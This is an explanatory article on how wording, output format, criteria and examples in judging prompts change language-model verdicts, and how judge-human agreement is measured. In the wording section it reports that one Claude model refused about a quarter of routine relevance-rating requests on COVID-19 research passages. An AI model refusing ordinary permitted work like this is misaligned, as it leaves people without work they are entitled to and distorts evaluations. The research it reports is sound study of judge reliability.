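# How Prompts Change the Judgments of Language Models: Wording, Tone, Output Format and Role Instructions

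## What is a model's judgment, and when does it count as human-aligned?

A large language model is a program that continues text. If the text ends with a request for a grade, the model continues it with a grade, and much AI research now relies on grades produced this way. A model in this role is called a judge. The item is what the judge grades, which may be an essay, an answer, a pair of answers or a description of what somebody did. The judging prompt is the rest of the input, including the instructions and the list of permitted replies. The verdict is the judge's decision, which may be a label, a score, a choice between two options or a stated opinion.

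A model's verdict depends on the judging prompt as well as on the item. Two researchers who give the same model the same essay can get different grades if they word the instructions differently. To assess whether either grade is good, researchers usually compare it with grades given by people.

### Where the practice came from and who uses it

Model judges took their current form in 2023. Chat assistants had begun to answer open-ended questions, the older automatic scores mostly measured similarity to a reference text, and human raters were slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed replacing the raters with a strong model. They wrote 80 questions with follow-ups (MT-Bench), had six models answer them, and collected about 3,000 votes on which answers were better from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding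 ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, both figures fell to between 63% and 67%.

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a task description, a criterion, evaluation steps that the model had written itself, and a blank form to fill in. GPT-4's scores for news summaries had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, compared with 0.474 for the best earlier method and 0.192 for a standard word-overlap score.

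*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of multilingual judging, separates current LLM judges that measure or compare things from those that produce labels for later analysis or training. Safety testing is mostly measurement. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 test transcripts for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort to help, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.6*. For training, *FairJudge* (2026) describes judges as a practical tool for preference-based alignment, in which the judge picks the better of two answers and the picks help to train another model.

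Liu and colleagues found that their judge scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones even when people preferred the latter, and warned that training a model on such scores might reinforce its existing tendencies. Few studies check for such problems. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies with a model judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

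### How a prompt becomes a verdict

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose a judging prompt ends by asking for one digit from 1 to 5. The model might assign a probability of 0.6 to "4", 0.3 to "3" and spread the rest over the other digits. These probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so any change to the prompt can shift them, even a synonym in the instructions or a different example. A small shift can change the verdict if "4" and "3" are nearly level, but not if "4" leads by a wide margin.

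Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, measured probabilities at this point. The prompts asked models from the Qwen2.5 family to rate summaries with a single digit, and Narayanan recorded the probabilities of the five digits without letting the models write anything. These probabilities always summed to at least 0.9997, so the request for a single digit had ruled out practically every other continuation.

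The request has that much influence because of how developers train these models. They first train a model to predict ordinary text, then train it further on instructions paired with good responses and on people's preferences between responses. After this training, a phrase such as "reply with a single digit" affects the output more than pages of surrounding material. Zheng and colleagues cited the preference training as their reason to expect human-like verdicts from such models.

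If the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the judge above will answer "4" on most runs and "3" on many others, even with an identical prompt. Researchers have to measure this variation between runs before they attribute a changed verdict to a change in wording. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, so the verdict depends on both the prompt and the reasoning, which also depends on the prompt.

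Text inside the item being judged can also change the verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten math questions, showing each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, it accepted a wrong answer as correct, including on problems it could solve when asked separately. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem first and put that solution into the judging prompt as a reference, the failures dropped to 3 of 20. The wrong answers were part of the text GPT-4 was continuing, and the same mechanism operates in newer models.

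### The parts of a judging prompt

Here is a short invented prompt, split into its parts.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Role | You are an impartial judge of answers to household questions. |
| Instruction | Decide whether the answer below should be accepted. |
| Criteria | Accept an answer if it is factually correct and a reader with no training could follow it. Ignore its length. |
| Example | Question: Why do onions make people cry? Answer: They just do. Verdict: reject |
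| Item | Question: Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge? Answer: Cold makes the starch form crystals sooner, and the bread turns firm. |
| Output format | Reply with one word: accept or reject. |

Only the fifth row is being judged. Whoever wrote the prompt chose the other rows and could have written most of them differently. The criteria could say how to treat an answer that is correct but incomplete, the example could show an answer being accepted, and the role could be left out. Many real prompts omit one or more of these parts, and some add others, such as G-Eval's list of steps.

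The prompt above asks for a yes/no verdict. A developer could also ask for a score from 1 to 5, or show two answers about bread and ask which is better. Zheng and colleagues describe the trade-off between scores and comparisons. Comparisons pick up small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (16 systems make 120 pairs). Scores need only one judgment per answer, but they can miss small differences and may shift when the developer switches to another judge model. Yes/no verdicts suit rules that a response either breaks or keeps, and they allow only two kinds of mistake, accepting a bad response and rejecting a good one.

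### Exams, ratings and moral questions

Some items have an answer that anyone can check. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took 600 question-and-answer pairs from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard exam questions, and asked ten models whether each answer was correct, giving them the verified answer as well. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the lowest accuracy was 92.7%. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers accepted the judges' verdict as the true label whenever at least 90% of them agreed, and labeled only the remaining items by hand.

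Ratings have no answer key, so the researchers in the same study compared the judges' sentiment and toxicity ratings of sentences with the average rating from 10 to 15 paid participants. A toxicity rating of 5 is correct only in the sense that people also gave about a 5. The judges did well overall, with an average bias of 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, but toxicity was harder to rate than sentiment. The typical error on a single sentence exceeded half a point for 83% of the judge set-ups on toxicity, compared with 3% on sentiment.

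Moral and political questions are even less like exam questions. People who accept the same facts disagree about whether a government may ban a protest during an emergency, and the average of their answers might not match anyone's view. There is no single human answer for a model to match, but it can match the view of a particular group or reproduce the spread of views in a population.

Accuracy on exam questions is weak evidence about the other cases because the answer key supplies both the facts and the standard. The judge mainly has to recognize whether two answers mean the same thing. Rating toxicity requires deciding how much offence warrants a 5, and reaching a moral verdict requires deciding how much weight to give liberty and safety. A model could know everything in the exam and still choose thresholds and weights that few people would. Good exam results do show that a model can read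 closely and follow instructions, which any judge needs to do.

Even on checkable questions, accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency as the share of a judge's errors that were acceptances of wrong answers. On items where nearly all the judges agreed, every error by GPT-5.5 was a wrongful rejection and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrongful acceptance. A developer who filtered training data with one of these models would get a rather different dataset than with the other.

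### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be misleadingly high when almost everything deserves acceptance, because two raters who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time without looking at the items.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain the correction with coins. Imagine that each rater tosses an unfair coin that lands on "accept" exactly as often as that rater really accepts. The two coins will match some of the time, and that is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

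κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take a judge and a person who each look at 100 answers.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 70 | 10 |
| **Judge rejects** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 answers, so raw agreement is 0.80. Each accepts 80 answers and rejects 20. By chance, they would both accept an answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the time and both reject one 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

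The 80% agreement gives a fairly poor kappa because, as the table shows, the person agrees with only 10 of the judge's 20 rejections. This matters if the judge is meant to catch bad answers, since the person would disagree with half of the answers it rejects. If the 80 agreements had been split evenly, with 40 joint acceptances and 40 joint rejections, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. For groups of more than two raters, researchers often use a related measure called Krippendorff's alpha, which also has a maximum of 1.

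For scores, correlation measures whether the judge's ratings rise and fall with people's. Signed bias is the average of the judge's score minus the human score, so it shows whether the judge is generous or harsh. Average error measures how far off the judge is on a typical item, regardless of direction. These measures can give very different results. If people give three essays 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the bias and the average error are both one full point. If the judge gives 4, 3 and 2 instead, the bias is zero, but the ranking is exactly backwards. Milder cases occur in real data. The older word-list programs that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested for sentiment had less bias than the model judges on average, but larger errors on individual sentences.

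All of these compare a judge with people. Whether a judge agrees with itself is a separate question, because a judge that gives every essay a 3 would be perfectly consistent even if its scores rarely matched people's. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) first tests whether a judge stays consistent under trivial edits to the prompt, and compares it with people only if it passes.

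### The limit that human disagreement sets

How much a model should be expected to agree with people depends on how much people agree with one another, which varies widely. The nine raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so disagreement among them can explain little of a judge's departure from their ratings. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The judge's agreement with the most common human label was higher where the people agreed more.

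A fair test therefore reports human-human agreement next to judge-human agreement. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable behavior, reports both. Its judge agreed with human raters on 86.7% of verdicts (kappa 0.71), and pairs of humans agreed on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). For that rubric, the judge agreed with a person about as often as another person did.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, although researchers often treat human-human agreement as a ceiling. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two noisy raters and trained a simple model on their labels. The raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, and the model agreed with them at about 0.35. If each yes/no item has a usual answer, which each person independently gives 90% of the time, two people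 agree 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01). A judge that always gives the usual answer agrees with each of them 90% of the time. This may be part of why GPT-4 agreed with humans more than they agreed with each other on MT-Bench.

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports a similar result on political material. Two graduate students and GPT-4.1 rated how strongly 100 model responses endorsed or rejected a position, on a five-point scale. The students gave the same score 56% of the time, with a kappa of 0.43. GPT-4.1 matched one student on 80% of the responses and the other on 62%. Its apparent quality as a judge depends a lot on which student provides the human reference, even though the task was only to identify the stance of a text, without taking a side.

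Narayanan found a much more extreme case in SummEval, the collection of news summaries on which G-Eval scored 0.514. Three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated all 1,600 summaries on four qualities. Narayanan's largest judge had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts, depending on the quality, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

Carelessness among the crowdworkers is a poor explanation for the judge's low correlation with them. One crowdworker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four. The best correlation any judge could reach with a panel's average score is the square root of the panel's reliability, which is about 0.91 for the crowdworkers. The judge wasn't too weak either, because the experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. Between the smallest model and one 64 times larger, average correlation with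 the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

The two panels were apparently rating different things. The experts' scores differed across the 16 systems that wrote the summaries, while the crowd's scores varied with the news article but hardly with the system. Narayanan could not identify the cause and does not claim that either panel was right.

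"Human-aligned" should therefore mean that a judge agrees with a named group of people on a named task, to a measured degree. For the SummEval judge, the group was three experts who rated the summaries twice and could see each other's first scores the second time.

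## How much does rewording an instruction change the verdict?

To measure the effect of wording, researchers give a judge the same item with two differently worded instructions that mean the same thing. They also send the same prompt twice to measure repeat noise, which is how much the judge's verdicts vary from run to run.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did both with 25 judges from eight developers. They collected 880 items that people had already labeled and divided them among four tasks: deciding whether a statement is factually correct, rating the coherence of a news summary from 1 to 5, picking the more relevant of two passages for a search query, and picking the better of two answers. The judge sees each item with two of the five instructions written for its task, and only the instruction changes. For example, one factuality pair is "Is this statement factually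 correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO".

### Subtracting repeat noise

Each judge saw every item four times, twice under each instruction. The measure is a simple subtraction:

effect of wording = agreement across wordings − agreement with itself

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a summary the same coherence rating under both wordings of the instruction 79.2% of the time, compared with 99.8% when it got the identical prompt twice. Rewording the instruction therefore changed about 21 more ratings per 100 summaries than repeating it did.

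Averaged over judges, rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks.

| Task | Average loss of agreement | Judges counted | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 0.181 | 19 | Yes |
| Factuality (yes/no) | 0.057 | 24 | Yes |
| Preference (A or B) | 0.045 | 20 | No |
| Relevance (A or B) | 0.034 | 24 | No |

The last column uses a threshold of 0.02, the smallest loss that Bellibatlu and colleagues considered important in practice. They set it after seeing the first judge's results. The column also groups the judges by developer, because models from one developer share training data and methods. Seven of the 25 models come from Alibaba, so a quirk they all inherited could otherwise be counted seven times. All four losses are clearly above 0.02 if the judges are treated as independent, but only the losses for coherence and factuality are when the judges are grouped.

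The averages also hide large differences between judges. On coherence, the loss was 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model.

### How noise can hide an effect

A small loss can mean that rewording has little effect on a judge, or that the judge's answers vary so much under the same wording that rewording can't reduce agreement much further. Suppose a judge answers "4" 60% of the time and "3" 40% of the time under one wording, and another wording reverses these chances. Two runs with the same wording match 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16), and two runs with different wordings match 48% of the time (0.24 + 0.24). The loss is only 0.04, even though the most likely verdict has changed. A judge that always answered "4" under one wording and always "3" under the other would have a loss of 1.

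In general, the expected loss on an item is half the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the example, that is (0.2² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.04. Any two wordings that give different probabilities will produce some loss on average, so only the size of the loss matters.

Real judges show the same problem. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash had a coherence loss of just 0.002, but it agreed with itself on only 63.0% of summaries when the prompt was identical and 62.8% when the wording changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded combinations of judge and task from the averages when the judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time, which removed 11 of the 98 combinations. Including them would reduce the average coherence loss from 0.181 to 0.158 and raise the average relevance loss from 0.034 to 0.039.

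Nearly all the judges ran at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token instead of sampling. Developers often use judges under less controlled conditions. When the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness (software that manages a model's work on longer tasks), which sent it 50 items at a time, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684. Its agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560. The measured effect of wording, which is the difference between these two kinds of agreement, therefore shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, even though the ratings had become much less dependable. Developers need both agreement figures because the difference alone would make the harness look better.

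### Why coherence ratings move the most

Part of the reason is that a five-point scale has more boundaries to cross. A judge that gives 3 and 4 nearly equal probability may change its rating after a slight shift, while a judge whose probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 70% still answers "yes". To test this, Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low". The average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, which is still the largest of the four but only about 1.3 times the loss on factuality, compared with three times before.

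Most of the changed ratings moved by a single point. Gemma 4 31B, for example, gave the same rating under both wordings for 84.8% of summaries, but its weighted kappa was 0.941. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. If a developer averages ratings over hundreds of summaries, many one-point changes may cancel out. They matter more if the developer accepts only summaries that score at least 4.

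The judges were also least accurate on coherence. The best of the 25 matched the experts' rating on 45.2% of summaries, while always answering "4" would have matched the experts on 34.8%. The measure of wording effects does not take accuracy into account.

### What counts as the same instruction

The current JudgeSense replaces an earlier version that its creators withdrew after reviewers examined it. The researchers had written the old benchmark's 75 items into the program's code but described them as taken from existing benchmarks. In every comparison the correct answer came first, so a judge that always said "A" looked accurate and perfectly stable. One factuality instruction asked whether a response contained errors, which reversed the meaning of "yes". A judge that understood both this instruction and the one it was paired with would give opposite replies, which the benchmark would count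 as a contradiction. The researchers had also concluded from the old version that the task matters more than the choice of judge, but they had tested only three models, all from one developer. The conclusion did not hold when they tested 25.

The new version presents each pair of answers in both orders and contains no reversed questions. It assumes that both instructions in each of the 40 pairs ask for the same judgment, but nobody independent has checked this. The instructions look similar, but one coherence instruction tells the judge to rate the text and another asks what score it "deserves", and a human rater might respond to that difference too. If some pairs differ in meaning, part of the loss is a reasonable response to a changed question. The results cover only English prompts, and no OpenAI model was among the judges.

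### Close calls

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used fewer items but repeated each one many more times. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question went against its own majority verdict. The instability was concentrated in 15 of the questions, where 23.6% of verdicts were in the minority, compared with 2.9% on the other 14.

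These figures differ slightly from pure repeat noise because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs. Some verdicts may have changed because an answer moved from first place to second. Setting the temperature to zero lowered the average minority share from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

For ten of the questions, Yagubyan also tried a second prompt and collected 20 verdicts with each prompt. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (ten questions for each of two judges). This 25% probably overstates the effect of wording, because the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions. If a judge is nearly split on a question, the majority can also differ by chance between two batches of 20 verdicts from the same prompt.

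The judges may have been split because the answers were often similar in quality. When Yagubyan had the same judges score each answer separately on a ten-point scale, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4. In JudgeSense, a clear majority of human voters preferred one answer in every preference item, and rewording caused a drop of only 0.045. The two studies differ in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if wording mostly affects verdicts on answers of similar quality. Rewording should therefore be more of a problem for a developer comparing two nearly equal models than for one comparing a strong model with a weak one.

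Repeating the same prompt and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, and 11 runs were needed for their majority to match it 95% of the time. Repetition can't remove the effect of the wording, though, because every run uses the same prompt.

### Is the sensitivity an artifact?

Hua and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies came from the way those studies scored answers. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" under one prompt and "It's Canberra, of course" under another. A program that accepts only an exact match will mark the second answer wrong, and the model will appear to have changed its answer. Other studies compared the probabilities of fixed answer options instead of scoring the model's written answers. In their summary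 of this work, Bellibatlu and colleagues report that scores varied less across prompts when a language model judged the answers.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this objection, which is about how models are scored, makes the question about judges more pressing. If researchers use a judge to remove one kind of sensitivity, they need to know how much sensitivity the judge adds, which is what JudgeSense measures.

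A program has to read each judge's reply, so formatting problems could affect the measured sensitivity to wording. JudgeSense counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement. On the relevance task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable replies 32.7% of the time under one wording and 12.2% under the other, which accounted for much of its apparent sensitivity. JudgeSense doesn't treat that result as evidence about wording. Several other judges gave unreadable replies in more than 5% of relevance cases, so formatting may also explain part of the small average loss on that task.

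On the coherence task, however, no judge gave more than 0.8% unreadable replies, which is far too few to explain a loss of 0.181, so the ratings themselves changed. Strict answer matching can't account for this effect, the largest here, though Hua and colleagues may well be right about many older results.

Wording can also affect whether a model gives a verdict at all. On the relevance passages, which come from COVID-19 research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of the requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet sometimes answered under one wording and refused under the other, so a developer who drops refusals would be comparing verdicts on two different sets of passages.

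### Wording compared with other choices

A developer who builds a judge also picks a model, a rating scale and a level of detail for the instructions. For sentiment and toxicity, Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested every combination of ten models, four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and three levels of detail, which makes 120 judges per task. For the exam answers, they tested every combination of the same models, three levels of detail and two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

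The minimal prompt stated the task in a sentence or two. The middle version added some guidance and three or four examples. The long one explained each point on the scale or the rules for correctness, listed steps to follow and gave more examples. These prompts differ in content, so they vary more than the paraphrases in JudgeSense.

The table shows how much the results changed when Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied one choice and kept the others fixed. For comparison, the average bias across all the rating judges was 0.11 points.

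| Choice varied | Shift in sentiment bias (points) | Shift in toxicity bias (points) | Exam verdicts that changed | Change in leniency (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 4.1% | 23.2 |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.5% | 18.1 |
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | not varied | not varied |
| Reasoning effort | not varied | not varied | 2.0% | 2.3 |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the model the dominant source of variance. This is clearly true for exam answers, especially the 47 hardest to classify, where changing the model altered 36.5% of verdicts and changing the level of detail altered 17.5%. For toxicity ratings, changing the scale shifted scores more on average than changing the model did, and in the worst case it moved a judge's average by 0.93 points. Most of the average shift came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges rated sentences as too toxic, perhaps because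 zero suggests "neutral" where the human scale started at "not at all toxic". Without the −3 to 3 scale, the average shift falls to 0.07, and the model again has the larger effect.

Some of the changed exam verdicts are probably due to random variation between runs. Lower reasoning effort had no significant effect on accuracy, leniency or the verdicts themselves, yet 2.0% of verdicts differed between the two effort settings. When the level of detail in the prompt changed, 2.5% differed, which is only slightly more. The effect of detail is much clearer in the direction of the changes than in their number.

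### How accuracy can hold while leniency moves

Leniency, the share of errors that are wrongful acceptances, fell from 81.3% with the minimal prompt to 52.4% with the long one, while accuracy barely changed. Together, the ten models gave about 12,000 verdicts per prompt across two levels of effort.

| | Minimal prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 330 | 249 |
| Right answers rejected | 76 | 226 |
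| All errors | 406 | 475 |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| Leniency | 81.3% | 52.4% |

With the long prompt, the judges accepted 81 fewer wrong answers and rejected 150 more right ones. Both changes made the judges stricter, but they largely offset each other in the total number of errors, which rose by only 69 in 12,000 verdicts.

The judges' strictness also affects the score of the model taking the exam. With the long prompt, the judges accepted 231 fewer answers (81 wrong and 150 right), so the exam score would drop by about 1.9 percentage points with no change in the answers. Two papers that used different judging prompts could rank two closely matched models differently, even if both reported 96% accuracy for their judges.

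The long prompt tells the judges to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to mark the whole response false if it contains one critical error. An answer that reaches the right result through a faulty argument should therefore pass under the minimal prompt and fail under the long one, so some of the 150 extra rejections may be correct under the stricter standard. The models also responded very differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 23 errors to 76, most of them wrongful rejections. Gemini 3.7 Flash remained extremely lenient with every prompt, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that did not become stricter.

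More detailed prompts brought toxicity ratings closer to people's, reducing the average bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points. They made almost no difference to sentiment ratings, where the minimal prompt already worked well.

### What averaging three models gains

No model agreed best with human toxicity ratings across all twelve combinations of scale and prompt. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, ranked first in four combinations but ninth of ten in two others. If a paper compares judges using only one prompt and scale, another reasonable prompt might therefore produce a different ranking.

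Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging the ratings of three different models reduced bias by 37.0% for sentiment and 34.6% for toxicity, compared with a single judge. Some models tend to rate too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. The prompt and scale could also differ between these three judges. When all three used the same prompt and scale, the reductions were 27.9% and 18.6%. Most of the benefit for sentiment thus comes from using different models, while for toxicity a good deal comes from mixing prompts and scales. Adding a second judge gave the largest single improvement.

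### Why equivalent wordings give different outputs

A language model receives "factually correct" and "accurate" as different tokens, even though people usually treat them as the same request. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) explains how such a difference can affect the output.

A model processes a prompt in layers. At each layer it represents the prompt so far as a long list of numbers, its internal state, and the state at the last layer determines the probabilities of the next token. Take two prompts with the same meaning, and call their states at some layer h₀ and h₁. Let f(h) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular next token, such as "4". If the two states are close together, the difference in output is approximately

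f(h₁) − f(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient, which describes how quickly f changes as each number in the state changes. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), the size of that sum is at most the product of the two lists' lengths:

|f(h₁) − f(h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

A rewording can have a large effect only if the output is sensitive to the state or the two prompts produce states that are far apart. Suppose the gradient has length 0.02. If the states are 5 apart, the log probability can change by at most 0.1, which multiplies or divides the probability by about 1.1. If they are 50 apart, the limit is 1, or a factor of about 2.7, so a rating with a probability of 0.30 could move to anywhere between 0.11 and 0.82.

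Liu and Chu measured these quantities for 12 ways of presenting a multiple-choice question. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. They contrast the language models, which did not bring equivalent prompts closer together, with an image classifier that did so for pictures of the same kind of object through most of its layers.

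A high bound allows a large difference in output but doesn't guarantee one. The approximation is also reliable only when the states are close, and a distance of 70 may be far outside that range. The derivation identifies a possible cause of the sensitivity, but it can't establish how much of the sensitivity is due to that cause.

Liu and Chu ran a steering test on pairs of equivalent prompts. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced its internal state at a chosen layer with the state from the other prompt, then let the remaining layers run as usual. In Qwen1.5 4B, the two prompts differed by 2.49 in the log probability of the correct answer, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the model cut the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The difference fell in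 all 11 models they tested.

The test shows that much of the effect of wording occurs through the model's internal state. The benefit is larger when the replacement is made at a deeper layer, but this is less informative because a later replacement leaves fewer layers in which the two computations can diverge again. The test also doesn't explain why training allows the model to process equivalent prompts so differently.

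Typing errors usually changed the model's internal state more than odd spacing or punctuation did, and replacing words with synonyms changed it least. A misspelled word often breaks into several unfamiliar tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens as they were.

### Templates and questions

Liu and Chu also asked whether the output depends more on the question or on the template, the fixed text around it. They combined 500 questions from each dataset with the 12 templates and calculated how much of the variation in the correct answer's raw score the question and the template each explained. The template explained far more than the question did in nine of the 11 models, all except the two smallest versions of GPT-2.

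The templates were less alike than the word "equivalent" suggests. Some ended with "Answer:" while others stopped after the last option, and only some told the model to reply with a letter. After a template that simply stops, a model may well start with a word such as "The", which lowers the score of every letter. If the scores for A, B, C and D all fall equally, the model still prefers the same answer. The finding shows that the surrounding text strongly influences what the model writes next, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that text reverses a choice.

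None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the main tests used multiple-choice questions. The mathematics applies to a judge of any size, but the measurements might not apply to current judges, which are far larger and have had much more training in following instructions.

### Changes that leave the answer the same

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that wording affects more than the final answers show. The study covered 50 open models with up to 72 billion parameters and broke each output down into "interactions", the contributions of particular combinations of words.

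Their example is the phrase "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. Researchers can measure the joint effect of the two words by masking them and recording how strongly the model favors the correct answer each time:

interaction = score with both − score with "green" only − score with "hand" only + score with neither

If the scores are 1.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0, the interaction is 1.2, so the words contribute much more together than separately. The same method works for larger groups, and all the interactions add up exactly to the model's original score. However, the number of masked versions of the text doubles with each added word, so ten words require 1,024.

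Qin and colleagues compared these interactions under templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. When the answer changed, about half of the important interactions switched from supporting the correct answer to opposing it, or the reverse. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of them changed sign, more than doubled or shrank to less than half, but these changes offset one another in the total.

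A developer who gets the same verdict from two wordings might therefore have less assurance about a third than it seems, though how much less is unclear. The interactions describe how a model responds when words are missing, and they add up to its score by construction, so they needn't correspond to separate steps in its computation. Most of these tests also used multiple-choice questions, although the main patterns held on more open tasks and with real paraphrases.

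Interactions were steadier in models trained to follow instructions than in the raw versions they came from, and steadier in larger models than in smaller ones. They were also steadier in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, than in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Adding worked examples to the prompt also helped, and in most models the first example made the largest difference. All four factors mainly stabilized interactions among a few words, while interactions among many words remained unstable.

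The finding about size seems to conflict with JudgeSense, where the effect of wording did not consistently improve across three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but the raw figures largely resolve the conflict. Agreement across wordings rose with size on all four tasks, for example from 0.852 to 0.888 to 0.952 on factuality and from 0.769 to 0.869 to 0.954 on preference. The larger models also agreed with themselves more when given the same prompt again, and gave fewer unreadable replies, so the subtraction removed most of the gain. Within this family, a developer who moves to a larger judge can expect fewer verdicts to change when someone rewrites the prompt, mainly because fewer would have changed even without the rewrite.

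## Do detailed criteria and examples bring verdicts closer to people's?

Besides paraphrasing a request, developers can add to it, for example by defining a criterion or showing the model a graded example. The addition may bring verdicts closer to people's by supplying information the model lacks, or it may make them differ more.

| Part of the prompt | What it can supply | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
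| Task description | Who needs the item, and for what | The human raters may have had another purpose in mind |
| Definition of a criterion | What a word such as "coherence" covers | The human raters may have used the word differently |
| Score levels | Where a 3 ends and a 4 begins | A borderline item may fit two levels or none |
| Worked examples | How strictly people applied the criteria | The judge may copy incidental features, such as length |
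| Reference answer | Facts the judge doesn't know | The judge may reject good answers that differ from it |

A judge model may not need all of this detail. Its training text includes many reviews, marked essays and style guides, so it can probably judge fluency without a definition. That text is less likely to show how strictly a particular panel of raters marked.

### Testing the parts separately

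In *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences*, Thomas and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft tested the parts of a prompt that asked how relevant a document was to a search query. Every version defined the scores 0, 1 and 2. The researchers tried every combination of five optional additions, which made 32 prompts. Across these prompts, the model's agreement with human assessors on 3,000 query-document pairs ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.64.

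| Addition | Average change in kappa |
|---|---|
| Scores for two aspects of relevance before the overall score | +0.21 |
| A longer account of what the searcher wanted | +0.06 |
| A short description of what the searcher wanted | +0.01 |
| A role (search quality rater) | −0.04 |
| A request for scores from five imagined raters | −0.13 |

The two aspects were how well the document matched the searcher's likely intent and how trustworthy it was. The prompt barely explained either one, and Thomas and colleagues suspected that working in steps mattered more than the choice of aspects. The judge writes the two aspect scores first, and they affect its overall score.

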